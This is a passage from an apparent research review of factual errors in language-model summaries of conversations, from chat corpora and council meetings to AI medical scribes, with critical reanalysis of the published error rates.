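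### Facts spread over several turns, and corrections

*Dialogue Inspectional Summarization with Factual Inconsistency Awareness* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese court case in which the stated size of a loan changes during the trial. The plaintiff first demands 50,000, then submits a loan note for 60,000. The defendant accepts that the note is for 60,000 but says that only 50,000 arrived. When the judge asks about this, the plaintiff claims to have handed over the other 10,000 in cash, has no proof, and settles for asking for 50,000. According to the model's summary, the defendant "borrowed $60,000". Every figure in that summary comes from the trial, but it presents a disputed amount as settled. The judge's account instead reports the amount on the note and that the plaintiff transferred 50,000.

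No experiment has varied how many turns a fact takes while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence concerns corrections within a single turn. Nathan, Kumar and Vepa (2023), in *Investigating the Role and Impact of Disfluency on Summarization*, trained BART on DialogSum and then tested it on the same test conversations with three kinds of disfluency added:

- In a repetition, the speaker says a word or phrase twice ("I don't don't want").
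- In a restart, the speaker abandons the beginning of a sentence and starts again.
- In a replacement, the speaker says the wrong thing and corrects it, as in "their internet no wait network settings".

A summary that tells people to update their internet settings would then be wrong, although the conversation includes the word "internet". The researchers scored factual consistency with UniEval, an automatic evaluator. They also trained a second model on a mix of fluent and disfluent conversations.

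| Test conversations | Trained on fluent conversations | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.820 | 0.830 |
| With restarts | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| With repetitions | 0.777 | 0.818 |
| With replacements | 0.746 | 0.808 |

Replacements lowered consistency most, and restarts hardly affected it. A replacement puts the wrong detail next to the right one, whereas the abandoned opening in a restart usually contains no competing fact. This suggests that corrections do more harm than disfluency itself.

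Errors by the automatic evaluator on disfluent text can't explain most of the drop in score, because the model trained on the mixture scored nearly as well on disfluent conversations as on the originals. The same training also raised the consistency score for summaries of real, hand-transcribed contact-centre calls from 0.420 to 0.500. The researchers examined 100 such calls and found at least one of the three disfluencies in 87 of them.

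*The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that false starts and self-repairs cause most of the loss in translation quality, and that filled pauses such as "um" do not. Self-repairs correspond to the replacements that hurt BART most in summarisation, but restarts, the counterpart of false starts, had only a small effect on summaries.

Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, altered the structure of whole conversations. In one test they cut an utterance into consecutive messages of five words each. In another, they had one speaker ask the other to repeat something, and the other rephrased it. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, confirmed that the original reference summary still fitted 97.5% of a sample of altered dialogues, so a good summariser should have written much the same summary as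 before.

The researchers measured the change in faithfulness as

$$\Delta z_f = \frac{|S(x, f(x)) - S(x, f(x'))|}{S(x, f(x))}$$

where $x$ is the original dialogue, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the summariser, and $S$ an automatic score for how well the dialogue matches the content of the summary. On SAMSum, averaged over BART, PEGASUS and T5, the change was 16% for split messages and 18% for repetitions. Because the formula ignores the sign, an improvement counts as much as a deterioration, so these figures are not increases in the error rate.

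Models tended to include whatever a speaker had repeated, even if they had left it out before it was repeated. They also favoured long utterances and the first utterance in a conversation. These tendencies mainly affect which facts a summary includes, and those facts can still be correct.

### Informal language and recognition errors

Ivan's offer to "take care of" Eric's parents illustrates how informal language can mislead a model. The phrase literally means looking after them, and the summary that Eric "can't take care of his parents" seems to come from that reading. Slang, irony and unfinished sentences could mislead a model similarly, but experiments have mostly tested simpler features, such as typing errors, because a program can insert them automatically.

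Gupta and colleagues tested several changes to single utterances:

| Change | Examples | Change in faithfulness score, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Misspellings, missing punctuation | 11.2% |
| Grammatical errors | Missing "the", wrong verb forms | 10.0% |
| Language use | Synonyms, imitated African American English | 9.0% |
| Spoken-language errors | "There" for "their", inserted "uhm" or "I believe" | 6.9% |

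All of these were smaller than the changes from split messages and repetitions. An added greeting had an even larger effect, 21%, although a greeting isn't an error. The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. In the results by model, the structural changes shift the score on SAMSum by only 5% to 7%, but in the results by type of change, each shifts it by at least 10%.

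Crowdworkers also compared the summaries from before and after each change to the dialogue, and their ratings ranked the changes in a different order. On SAMSum, typing errors altered the summaries by 34% on the crowdworkers' scale and greetings by 22%. The crowdworkers judged only how similar the two summaries were, so their ratings can't show whether the new summary was wrong.

Two instruction-tuned models not trained on the corpus were more sensitive to changes in the conversation than the fine-tuned models. On customer-service conversations from Twitter, changes to single utterances altered the summaries of one of them, Flan-T5, by 38%, compared with 17% for the fine-tuned models. Both instruction-tuned models are from 2022, and larger, newer ones may react differently. Making the fine-tuned models larger had little effect, and training on altered conversations did not help consistently.

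Recognition errors can do more damage when they are dense, as in the noisy French debates, but even there they did less damage than the loss of formatting and speakers' names. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (2026) grouped recordings of children who stutter by how often disfluencies occurred. The faithfulness of audio language models' summaries varied considerably between the groups. This is a correlation, and recordings with more stuttering may also differ in other ways.

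In *CADS*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) reviewed 133 papers on dialogue summarisation and concluded that better training had substantially reduced the problems with informal language, but that comprehension and factuality remained difficult. If informal language were the main cause of factual errors, factuality should have improved as well.

### From first-person talk to third-person report

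When a speaker says "I don't have time", a summary can report either that the person had no time or that the person claimed to have none. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, count the wrong choice as one of ten error types, which they divide into errors about the conversation as a whole and errors about the content of a turn. They illustrate the types with a chat in which a person asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe.

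| Level | Error type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | The summary reverses the last two turns |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | It leaves out the assistant's final question |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | The assistant finds the recipe yummy |
| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | The summary calls the person "she" |
| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | "The assistant began looking up a recipe" |
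| Within a turn | Wrong linking | The recipe has roasted potato and beet salad |
| Within a turn | Changed meaning | The person asks for steak and tofu |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic conversation | The person also asks for a side of greens |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic context | The person was probably hungry |
| Within a turn | Missed conversation | The summary omits the potato salad |

Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with instructions to be faithful and concise. Two annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. At least one hallucination error appeared in 70.3% of the summaries, which averaged 4.3 sentences. If errors are independent across sentences, roughly a quarter of sentences contain a hallucination error.

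The categories are strict. "The assistant began looking up a recipe" is an error because nobody can tell from the chat whether it did. Turning a question into a statement or exaggerating a word counts as changed meaning, and a correct explanation of a term counts as extrinsic context. A missed detail is an error even when a good summary would leave it out, and 73.4% of summaries miss at least one. The 70.3% excludes omissions and viewpoint distortions.

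Viewpoint distortion, in which the summary presents a speaker's claim as fact, occurred in 20.8% of summaries, mostly near the beginning. People often opened by explaining why they were asking, and the model repeated the explanation as true. Ramnath and colleagues consider this harmless in casual settings but serious in settings such as a conversation between a bank and its client. Viewpoint distortion isn't an error under the usual definition of factual consistency. For example, "Lena starts a job in Canberra in March" is consistent with a chat in which Priya says so, but it is a viewpoint distortion because it doesn't attribute the claim to Priya.

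Errors at the level of the whole dialogue affected 24% of summaries. This figure must exclude omissions, because missed turns alone affected 29.7%, and presumably covers mainly wrong turn order and confused speakers. Hallucinations within a turn affected 62% of summaries. Most of these, such as a changed word or an added explanation, could also occur in a summary of an article.

A model has few chances to mistake one person for another when a conversation has only two participants, one of them an AI assistant, so chats between friends could have more errors of this kind. None of the summaries assumed a speaker's gender or background, probably because the speakers were labelled only "Human" and "Assistant".

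All these figures are counts. To test whether the change of viewpoint causes errors, researchers could rewrite a conversation in the third person, summarise both versions and compare the errors. Neither *DIAL-SUMMER* nor the perturbation studies did this.

### Refused and open proposals

In one dialogue, Eric hesitates about going to a wedding but then says "okay man, if you say so", and when Ivan tells him to just be there, he answers "alright". Plain BART generated a summary saying that Eric "is not sure if he's going to the wedding", which reflects his first reaction but misses his later agreement. The opposite mistake would be to say that Eric is coming if he had only promised to think about it.

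Wang and colleagues count such cases as negation errors, a category that covers both a missing "not" and wrong conclusions from contradictory or unconfirmed events. These errors were less common than confusion over people or details. Negation and modality errors (a wrong "not" or "may") were rare in the SAMSum sample from Tang and colleagues. They were mostly more common on AMI, where participants discuss many options before deciding. Most other errors were also more common there, so open proposals may not be the reason.

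CONFIT offers little evidence about the cause. Negation errors on SAMSum fell from 4% to 1% for BART and from 7% to 2% for PEGASUS, although none of the faulty training summaries was designed to target negation. Modality errors fell from 6% to 1% for BART but rose from 3% to 5% for PEGASUS and from 5% to 8% for T5. Each change involves at most five summaries. Kirstein and colleagues mention that negation may have become a less relevant difficulty as models improved.

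## Large language models as summarisers of conversation, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 made fewer factual errors on the same short chats than BART and the other fine-tuned summarisers. BART mostly misreported what the speakers had said, while GPT-4 often added something plausible that they had never said.

This comparison comes from Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*. They had GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B summarise conversations from SAMSum and DialogSum, using a prompt without examples. Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had already annotated fine-tuned models' summaries of the same conversations. Two fact-checkers trained in linguistics then marked every stretch of words in the new summaries that distorted the conversation or lacked support in it.

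About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate of any model on every set of conversations. Alpaca roughly matched BART on DialogSum but did worse on SAMSum. The paper also reports a rate of over 30% for large language models in general, but this presumably pools GPT-4 with Alpaca, so it shouldn't be quoted as GPT-4's rate.

The rates for the fine-tuned models come from the earlier annotators, and a difference in strictness could explain part of the gap. She and colleagues found errors in only 11.3% of GPT-4's summaries of Wang and colleagues' 150 chats, about half the 23% that Ferracane and colleagues report for a larger set that includes those chats. She and colleagues may have found fewer because they had no category for plausible guesses, which made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca. If each faulty summary had one error, leaving out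 the guesses would lower the 23% to about 14%.

### Circumstantial inference

One of the paper's authors, a linguist, sorted the errors into types. Five of them concern the content of the summary:

| Error type | Conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inference | Greg and Betsy discuss who will pick up Johnny | Johnny is "their son" |
| Logical error | Jane suggests meeting at 4:30 instead of 5 | Jane suggests meeting later |
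| World knowledge | A speaker will vote for "Biden" | The speaker will vote for Joe Biden |
| Referential error | The second speaker asks the first to call or email | The first speaker invites the second to call or email |
| Figurative misinterpretation | Alyssa mocks a singer's version of the national anthem | Alyssa likes it |

A sixth type covers nonsensical text, such as BART's ungrammatical sentences.

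Only 1% of BART's errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 38% for the two large language models. The share of logical errors fell from over half of BART's errors to 17%. The newer models must have made more circumstantial inferences, not just fewer errors of other types. Otherwise, the other errors would have had to become about 60 times rarer, and the overall error rates differ far less than that.

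In the chat about Johnny, Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work, and she asks, "What about Johnny?" He wants her to pick Johnny up, but she is working late too, and Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. Neither of them says whose child Johnny is.

Ferracane and colleagues explain this omission with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so it would be odd for either of them to say it. A reader of the summary does not know, and GPT-4 added an inference about who he is.

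Such inferences are arguably acceptable, because a summary may include what its source implies, and people imply much of what they communicate in conversation. Two adults who divide up the kindergarten runs are very probably the child's parents. A summary that avoided this inference would have to leave Johnny unexplained, and the resulting confusion could be worse for the reader than a small risk of error. Ferracane and colleagues consider such inferences potentially useful in everyday conversation, especially when the dialogue is ambiguous.

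However, Grice's maxim explains only why the speakers left a fact out, and an outsider can't use it to work out what the fact was. Johnny could be a grandson, or Betsy's child from an earlier relationship. The inference in another of the paper's examples has even weaker support. Peyton has been asking Cameron for a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton their daughter, although "honey" would suit a wife or husband at least as well. The summary also words this guess as flatly as everything else, so a reader can't tell which parts to doubt.

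Under the definition of factual consistency used here, a circumstantial inference is an extrinsic error, because the conversation suggests it without directly supporting it. However, the line between such an inference and an acceptable implication is blurred. The annotators were told not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences, so they must have decided that "their son" was neither. Other annotators could decide differently, so it is best to report these cases separately in an error count. The harm from a wrong guess also depends on the setting. A mistake about a family relationship usually matters less than a wrong diagnosis inferred from talk about blood sugar.

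Newer models still add explanations of this kind. In the Llama 3.3 summaries that Ramnath and colleagues annotated, added explanations and invented statements appeared mostly at the end, while changed meanings and wrongly linked details appeared mostly in the middle.

Referential errors were about as common a type for the large language models as for the fine-tuned ones, but the kinds of referential error differed. For BART, 95% were coreference errors, in which a pronoun or noun refers to the wrong person or thing. For GPT-4 and Alpaca, 42% were coreference errors and 58% were misattributions, which credit information or a statement to the wrong source.

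### Interviews and council meetings

Most SAMSum and DialogSum conversations are shorter than a page. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024; not the Tang of *CONFIT*) used longer ones, taking 50 broadcast interviews from MediaSum and 50 city council meetings from MeetingBank, with transcripts of 800 to 1,200 words each. A language model proposed three topics for each transcript, and five models wrote a short summary on every topic. This produced 1,479 usable summaries with 3,966 sentences.

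Professional linguistic annotators judged whether the transcript stated or implied each summary sentence, and explained every error they found. They classed about three quarters of the topics as main and the rest as marginal, meaning that the speakers had barely discussed them. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of sentences with an error and the second is the percentage of summaries with one.

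| Model | Interviews, main topics | Interviews, marginal topics | Meetings, main topics | Meetings, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 / 22.2 | 13.6 / 27.2 | 4.4 / 10.9 | 9.4 / 19.8 |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6 / 35.9 | 27.2 / 48.2 | 13.7 / 31.5 | 26.2 / 44.8 |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4 / 35.9 | 27.2 / 44.4 | 15.8 / 41.3 | 25.4 / 46.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6 / 42.7 | 35.8 / 55.4 | 17.6 / 33.0 | 36.8 / 58.0 |
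| WizardLM-7B | 29.1 / 49.6 | 36.4 / 54.8 | 21.3 / 35.6 | 42.4 / 49.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's figures of 8.8% and 22.2% describe the same summaries, and the difference between them is almost exactly what summary length predicts. The summaries have about 2.7 sentences on average, so the formula for independent errors gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.088)^{2.7} \approx 0.22$$

For main topics in meetings, the same calculation converts an inconsistency rate of 4.4% per sentence into 11.4% per summary, close to the observed 10.9%. The fit is partly luck, because the average of 2.7 sentences per summary covers all five models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries were slightly shorter than most.

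On marginal topics the formula predicts too many faulty summaries. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on interviews it predicts 33%, but the observed share was 27.2%. For WizardLM-7B on meetings, where 42.4% of sentences were wrong, it predicts that even two-sentence summaries would contain an error 67% of the time, but only 49.0% of summaries did. The errors must therefore have clustered in the same summaries, as would happen if a model with little knowledge of a topic gets the whole summary wrong.

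Counting errors by summary or by sentence also affects the conclusion about model size. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models do not necessarily write more consistent summaries, and cite WizardLM-13B, which had more faulty summaries of meetings than WizardLM-7B. But the larger model's summaries averaged 73 words and the smaller model's 51. When counted by sentence, WizardLM-13B was more accurate than WizardLM-7B in all four columns. The further gain from 13B to 30B was small, and on marginal topics there was none.

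All five models made more errors on marginal topics, mostly by adding information that was not in the transcript. They seem to have used general knowledge to write about topics the speakers had hardly mentioned. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this far less than the others. It often wrote about a different topic instead, and occasionally responded that the requested one was not in the document.

The errors on main topics were more varied. One summary gave 300,000 as the total number of jobs that three carmakers planned to cut, although the figures in the transcript add up to 100,000. Another stated that a judge "has allowed" students to graduate, when it was only possible that the ruling would allow this. A third described a trial as about to begin when it was about to resume. Tang and colleagues also count it as an error when a summary reports an opinion as fact. For example, one summary stated that the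 airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, which was a speaker's argument. Ramnath and colleagues left such cases out of their hallucination rate.

On main topics, the average error rate was higher for interviews (17.5% of sentences) than for meetings (14.4%). On marginal topics, both rates were 27.8%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference on main topics arises because the information on a topic is spread over more turns in the interviews, but they did not test this.

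### Scores per fact for 28 models

Newer evaluations usually replace human annotators with a large language model, which makes much larger samples affordable. The largest for conversation is OmniCSEval, from *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,800 conversations from 13 corpora, divided equally among six scenarios. The researchers gave each conversation to 28 models with the instruction "Summarize the above conversation", producing 50,400 summaries.

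They scored faithfulness in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits each summary into single facts, such as "Tucker finishes in about 20 minutes".
2. Three other models check that the summary really contains each fact, and a majority vote removes those it does not. This removed only 0.22% of about 1.1 million facts.
3. DeepSeek-V3.2 decides whether the conversation supports each remaining fact.

A summary's score is the percentage of its facts that the conversation supports, and a model's score is the average over its summaries. None of the 28 models tested was used for scoring.

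| Scenario | Average length in tokens | Average number of speakers | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 2.1 | 93.9% | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| Customer service | 266 | 2.0 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 80.9% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 2.0 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 84.6% |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 5.8 | 96.7% | 97.5% | 76.9% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 8.1 | 97.6% | 98.2% | 80.8% |
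| Screenplays | 12,868 | 19.2 | 96.8% | 97.1% | 81.4% |
| All | 4,394 | 6.5 | 96.3% | 96.4% | 81.6% |

GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 96.4%, and the weakest model, GLM-Z1-9B, had 91.0%. These are high scores, but a summary contains many facts. Dividing 1.1 million facts by 50,400 summaries gives about 22 per summary. If GPT-5's summaries also had 22 facts each and errors were independent, the share with at least one unsupported fact would be

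$$1 - 0.964^{22} \approx 0.55$$

More than half of the summaries would then contain an error. Zhou and colleagues do not report the actual share, which could in theory be anywhere from 3.6% to 79% depending on how errors cluster. It also depends on how long GPT-5's own summaries are, since the average of 22 covers all 28 models.

The judge's mistakes add further uncertainty. On facts that people had also labelled, its error rates on supported and unsupported facts totalled about 26%. It rejected only about 5% of all facts in the main test, so it can't have wrongly rejected many supported ones. Most of the 26% must therefore come from accepting unsupported facts, which suggests that the judge misses at least a fifth of all unsupported facts.

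### Why daily chats score lowest

Of the 28 models, 25 were least faithful when summarising daily-life conversations. The other three, all small, did worse on screenplays. This is surprising because the daily-life conversations, which come from SAMSum and DialogSum, are short and usually have only two speakers. Meetings are almost 50 times as long and have eight speakers on average, yet nearly every model scored highest on them. The length of a conversation and the number of speakers therefore can't be the main reasons for unsupported facts in these summaries.

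Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to open-ended, informal talk. GPT-5 scored 2.7 points higher on customer-service conversations than on daily ones, which gives this some support because both kinds are about equally short and have two speakers. Friends and family can leave much more unsaid than a customer explaining a problem to a stranger, and the models may be filling these gaps with circumstantial inferences. The study did not sort unsupported facts by type, so this is a guess. The judge could also be more lenient on meetings, because a long transcript offers more passages that seem to support a claim.

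The ranking also applies only to single facts. One of the paper's examples, a summary of a chat about a parcel, contains 12 facts. At GPT-5's rate of 6.9% unsupported facts for daily life, a summary of that size has a 58% chance of containing an error. At its rate of 1.8% for meetings, a summary with 47 facts has the same chance. Meeting summaries could well be that long, since one of the paper's medical examples has 56 facts. Someone reading a whole meeting summary may therefore be as likely to encounter an error as someone reading a chat summary.

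### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has helped greatly in mathematics and programming. OmniCSEval includes five pairs of closely related models, one with reasoning and one without. Besides faithfulness, the study measured completeness (the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary includes) and conciseness (the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact). The arrows lead from the model without reasoning to the one with it.

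| Model or pair | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 60.1% → 71.7% | 75.8% → 83.4% | 96.2% → 95.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% → 68.9% | 76.9% → 83.6% | 95.3% → 93.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3% → 61.7% | 81.4% → 85.8% | 95.5% → 95.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2% → 60.0% | 77.6% → 81.6% | 94.2% → 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9% → 56.8% | 76.6% → 81.3% | 92.9% → 92.6% |

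(For DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness, the paper's main table has 95.3%, but its text has 95.7%, which is also the average of the model's six scenario scores.)

Reasoning made summaries more complete and more concise in every pair, but never more faithful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it increases the risk of hallucination, but the evidence for this is weak. The last three rows provide the fairest comparison, where the same model ran with reasoning switched on or off, and faithfulness fell by 0.4 points at most. The larger drop of 1.4 points for Qwen3-235B is between two separately released versions, which may differ in other ways. At 22 facts per summary, that drop would mean one more unsupported fact in about every three summaries, and DeepSeek's drop would mean one in about every nine. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either.

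More complete summaries can contain more errors. GPT-5 included 81.7% of the key facts, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4o from nine months earlier, but their faithfulness was practically the same. If GPT-5 achieves this by stating more facts per summary, its summaries will contain more unsupported facts on average, even though each fact is just as reliable. A reader may well accept this in exchange for a fuller summary.

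Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a more negative conclusion about reasoning in *Reasoning or Not?*. They compared OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with related non-reasoning models on SAMSum, DialogSum, QMSum and a Chinese customer-service corpus. The reasoning models generally scored lower on ROUGE and similar measures, and the paper describes them as prone to factual inconsistencies.

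However, the study gives no error rate. Its evidence on consistency comes from three language models' rankings of summaries of 100 SAMSum chats. DeepSeek-V3 ranked above DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B above QwQ-32B, while o1 and GPT-4o were about equal. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, so each ranked its own summaries alongside those of other models. They were also instructed to rank summaries by how well they matched the reference, which may favour summaries that resemble it over equally accurate ones that don't.

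The paper's main example of a factual problem is mistaken. In one chat, Oli reports a car accident on Circle Drive and writes, "I tried to get to the Circle Mall". The paper highlights this detail in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a possible hallucination, although it is in the chat. The model's summary does place the accident "near Circle Mall", which Oli never says, but this is a small circumstantial inference that the human-written reference summary also makes.

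Jin and colleagues also had language models rate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the 100 chats. The ratings were high for relevance and logical validity, but they were almost unrelated to the quality of the final summaries.

### Human references scored by the same method

Zhou and colleagues also scored the reference summaries that came with the 13 corpora. The conversations supported only 81.6% of the facts in these references, compared with at least 91.0% for every model. The references included 39.1% of the key facts, less than half the share that GPT-5 included.

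Many reference summaries were never meant to be checked against the transcript alone, so these figures do not show that people summarise less accurately than the weakest language model. The broadcasters' overviews in MediaSum, for example, can mention things that nobody says in the interview, and these would count as unsupported, as similar additions did in XSum. Among the references, those for media interviews have the lowest score, 76.9%, which fits this explanation.

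This explanation works less well for the daily-life scenario, where the writers had only the conversation to summarise, yet the automatic judge still marked 15.1% of the facts in the references as unsupported. Half of these references come from SAMSum, and Wang and colleagues' annotators found an error in only 17% of SAMSum references. If SAMSum's references are typical of the scenario, both figures can be right only if nearly every fact in the faulty references is wrong. That is implausible, so either DialogSum's references are much worse or the judge rejects facts that people would accept.

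The second possibility would make the comparison between people and models unfair. Terse human wording may be harder to split into clear facts. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which language models used as judges favoured machine-written summaries over human ones. Even if the judge is wrong about some facts, the references omit so much that they are still a poor standard for training or scoring a current model.

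### Telephone calls and the newest models

Sung and colleagues tested a harder kind of source, unplanned telephone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. GPT-4o wrote a 200-word summary of each call from each of three English versions: a human translation, a machine translation of the correct transcript, and a machine translation of a transcript with speech-recognition errors. The researchers checked all the summaries against the human translation.

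The share of supported facts stayed above 90% for all three versions, but the share of important facts covered by the summaries fell by almost half with the worst version. According to the researchers, GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries when the text was garbled, so it lost more information than it invented. For example, a vague statement that two relatives discussed family news can be true even when the transcript is barely readable.

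The 90% is probably too favourable, so the drop in coverage is better supported than the apparent stability of faithfulness. In a separate test on whole conversations, the fact-checking program rejected only 39.7% of unsupported statements at the threshold the researchers chose. It often failed when a statement swapped the speakers or changed the tense, and recognition errors could easily cause such mistakes in a summary.

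This study dates from November 2026, but GPT-4o is a model from 2024. The newest summariser in OmniCSEval, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came out in November 2025, and the benchmark includes no Claude model. A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no results on dialogue summaries for models released since mid-2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 therefore appear to have no published error rate for this task, though a developer or news outlet may have reported one elsewhere.

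## Errors in medical notes written from doctor-patient conversations, 2023 to 2026

AI scribes are a widespread use of conversation summarisation. The software records a medical consultation, a speech recogniser transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured draft note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it.

Suppose that Ms Reid sees her doctor about two weeks of breathlessness, and her brother comes with her. The doctor asks, "Any chest pain?" and she says no. Her brother adds, "I had a heart attack at 48." A correct note would say that Ms Reid has no chest pain and that her brother had a heart attack at 48. A faulty one might give Ms Reid both the chest pain and the heart attack. Such errors can arise at three stages:

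- In transcription, the recogniser misses her quiet "no", and the model takes the doctor's question for a symptom.
- In speaker attribution, the software labels the brother's sentence as Ms Reid's, so his heart attack becomes part of her history.
- In summarising, the model has a correct transcript but drops the "no" or confuses the two people.

If a mistake occurs at either of the first two stages, the note can match the software's transcript and still be wrong. To find these errors, an evaluator needs the recording, a reliable transcript or the doctor's memory of the visit.

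### Simulated consultations

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest sentence-by-sentence check of such notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, almost all written by GPT-4 from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

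| | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and about 30% negated a clinically relevant fact. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned.

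A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but the notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35$$

The same calculation gives about 17% of notes with a major hallucination. The true shares were probably somewhat lower, because the errors were concentrated in some notes. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, which produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes.

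The 1.47% also pools results from good and bad prompts, an attempt to repair deliberately faulty notes, and a set of notes by clinicians, so it is not the rate of any one system. With one of the two best prompts, GPT-4 made one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. With the other, it made two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus, which develops a scribe.

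In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three unnamed commercial scribes on the same 142 mock or scripted consultations. Two of the products received audio and the third received transcripts, and together they produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors. Two language models then tried to refute each error it had rated as important, and a third model broke ties. Counting omissions, 31.3% of notes had at least one important error that was not refuted, and rates for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%.

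Some of the errors resemble those in Ms Reid's note. One note recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Another recorded that a patient had denied swelling and redness, although the patient had reported inflamed knees and the doctor had found both signs. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one visit, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed this to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as applied. BART had also made errors on self-corrections in DialogSum.

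Some of the errors arose because the scribes had no access to a patient record during the test. They often invented a name, a sex or a date that a record might have supplied. Excluding these errors lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%.

The instructions for reviewing errors mattered even more. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on 115 of the notes:

| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with an error |
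|---|---|---|
| Both models, with a third for ties | Refute the error if at all defensible | 27.8% |
| The less strict model alone | Refute the error if at all defensible | 54.8% |
| The stricter model alone | Keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

Two clinicians then checked samples of the flagged errors. They upheld 32 of the 33 that had passed the strict review, but also all 13 that it had rejected. Either the strict review discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags. The researchers sell evaluation tools but did not use their own products in this study.

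### Real consultations

Counts from real visits rely mostly on doctors judging their own notes. For Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for two months in 2024. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians rated 356 of them:

- 18% omitted something the physician would have included.
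- 11.5% contained a hallucination, meaning information that nobody had discussed.
- 9.3% contained real information from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or included by mistake. The brother's heart attack would belong here.

The physicians took points off 32% of the drafts for at least one error. They usually rated a draft a few hours after the visit, without a recording, so they probably missed some errors. They had also volunteered to try the scribe. Their figure of 11.5% therefore doesn't show that scribes hallucinate less in real consultations than in simulated ones.

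Other reports from real clinics are less precise. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including medications, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned. The share of faulty notes could be far lower than this share of staff. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, which also relies on clinicians' checks of their own notes, describes hallucinations and omissions as infrequent in one medical group.

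Drug names are hard to transcribe because many are rare words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports two cases from a Dutch-speaking clinic. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor will probably notice mistakes this absurd, but substituting another real drug is more dangerous. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, one scribe changed Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an allergy tablet. Readers can't tell from the note alone whether the recogniser or the language model made the change.

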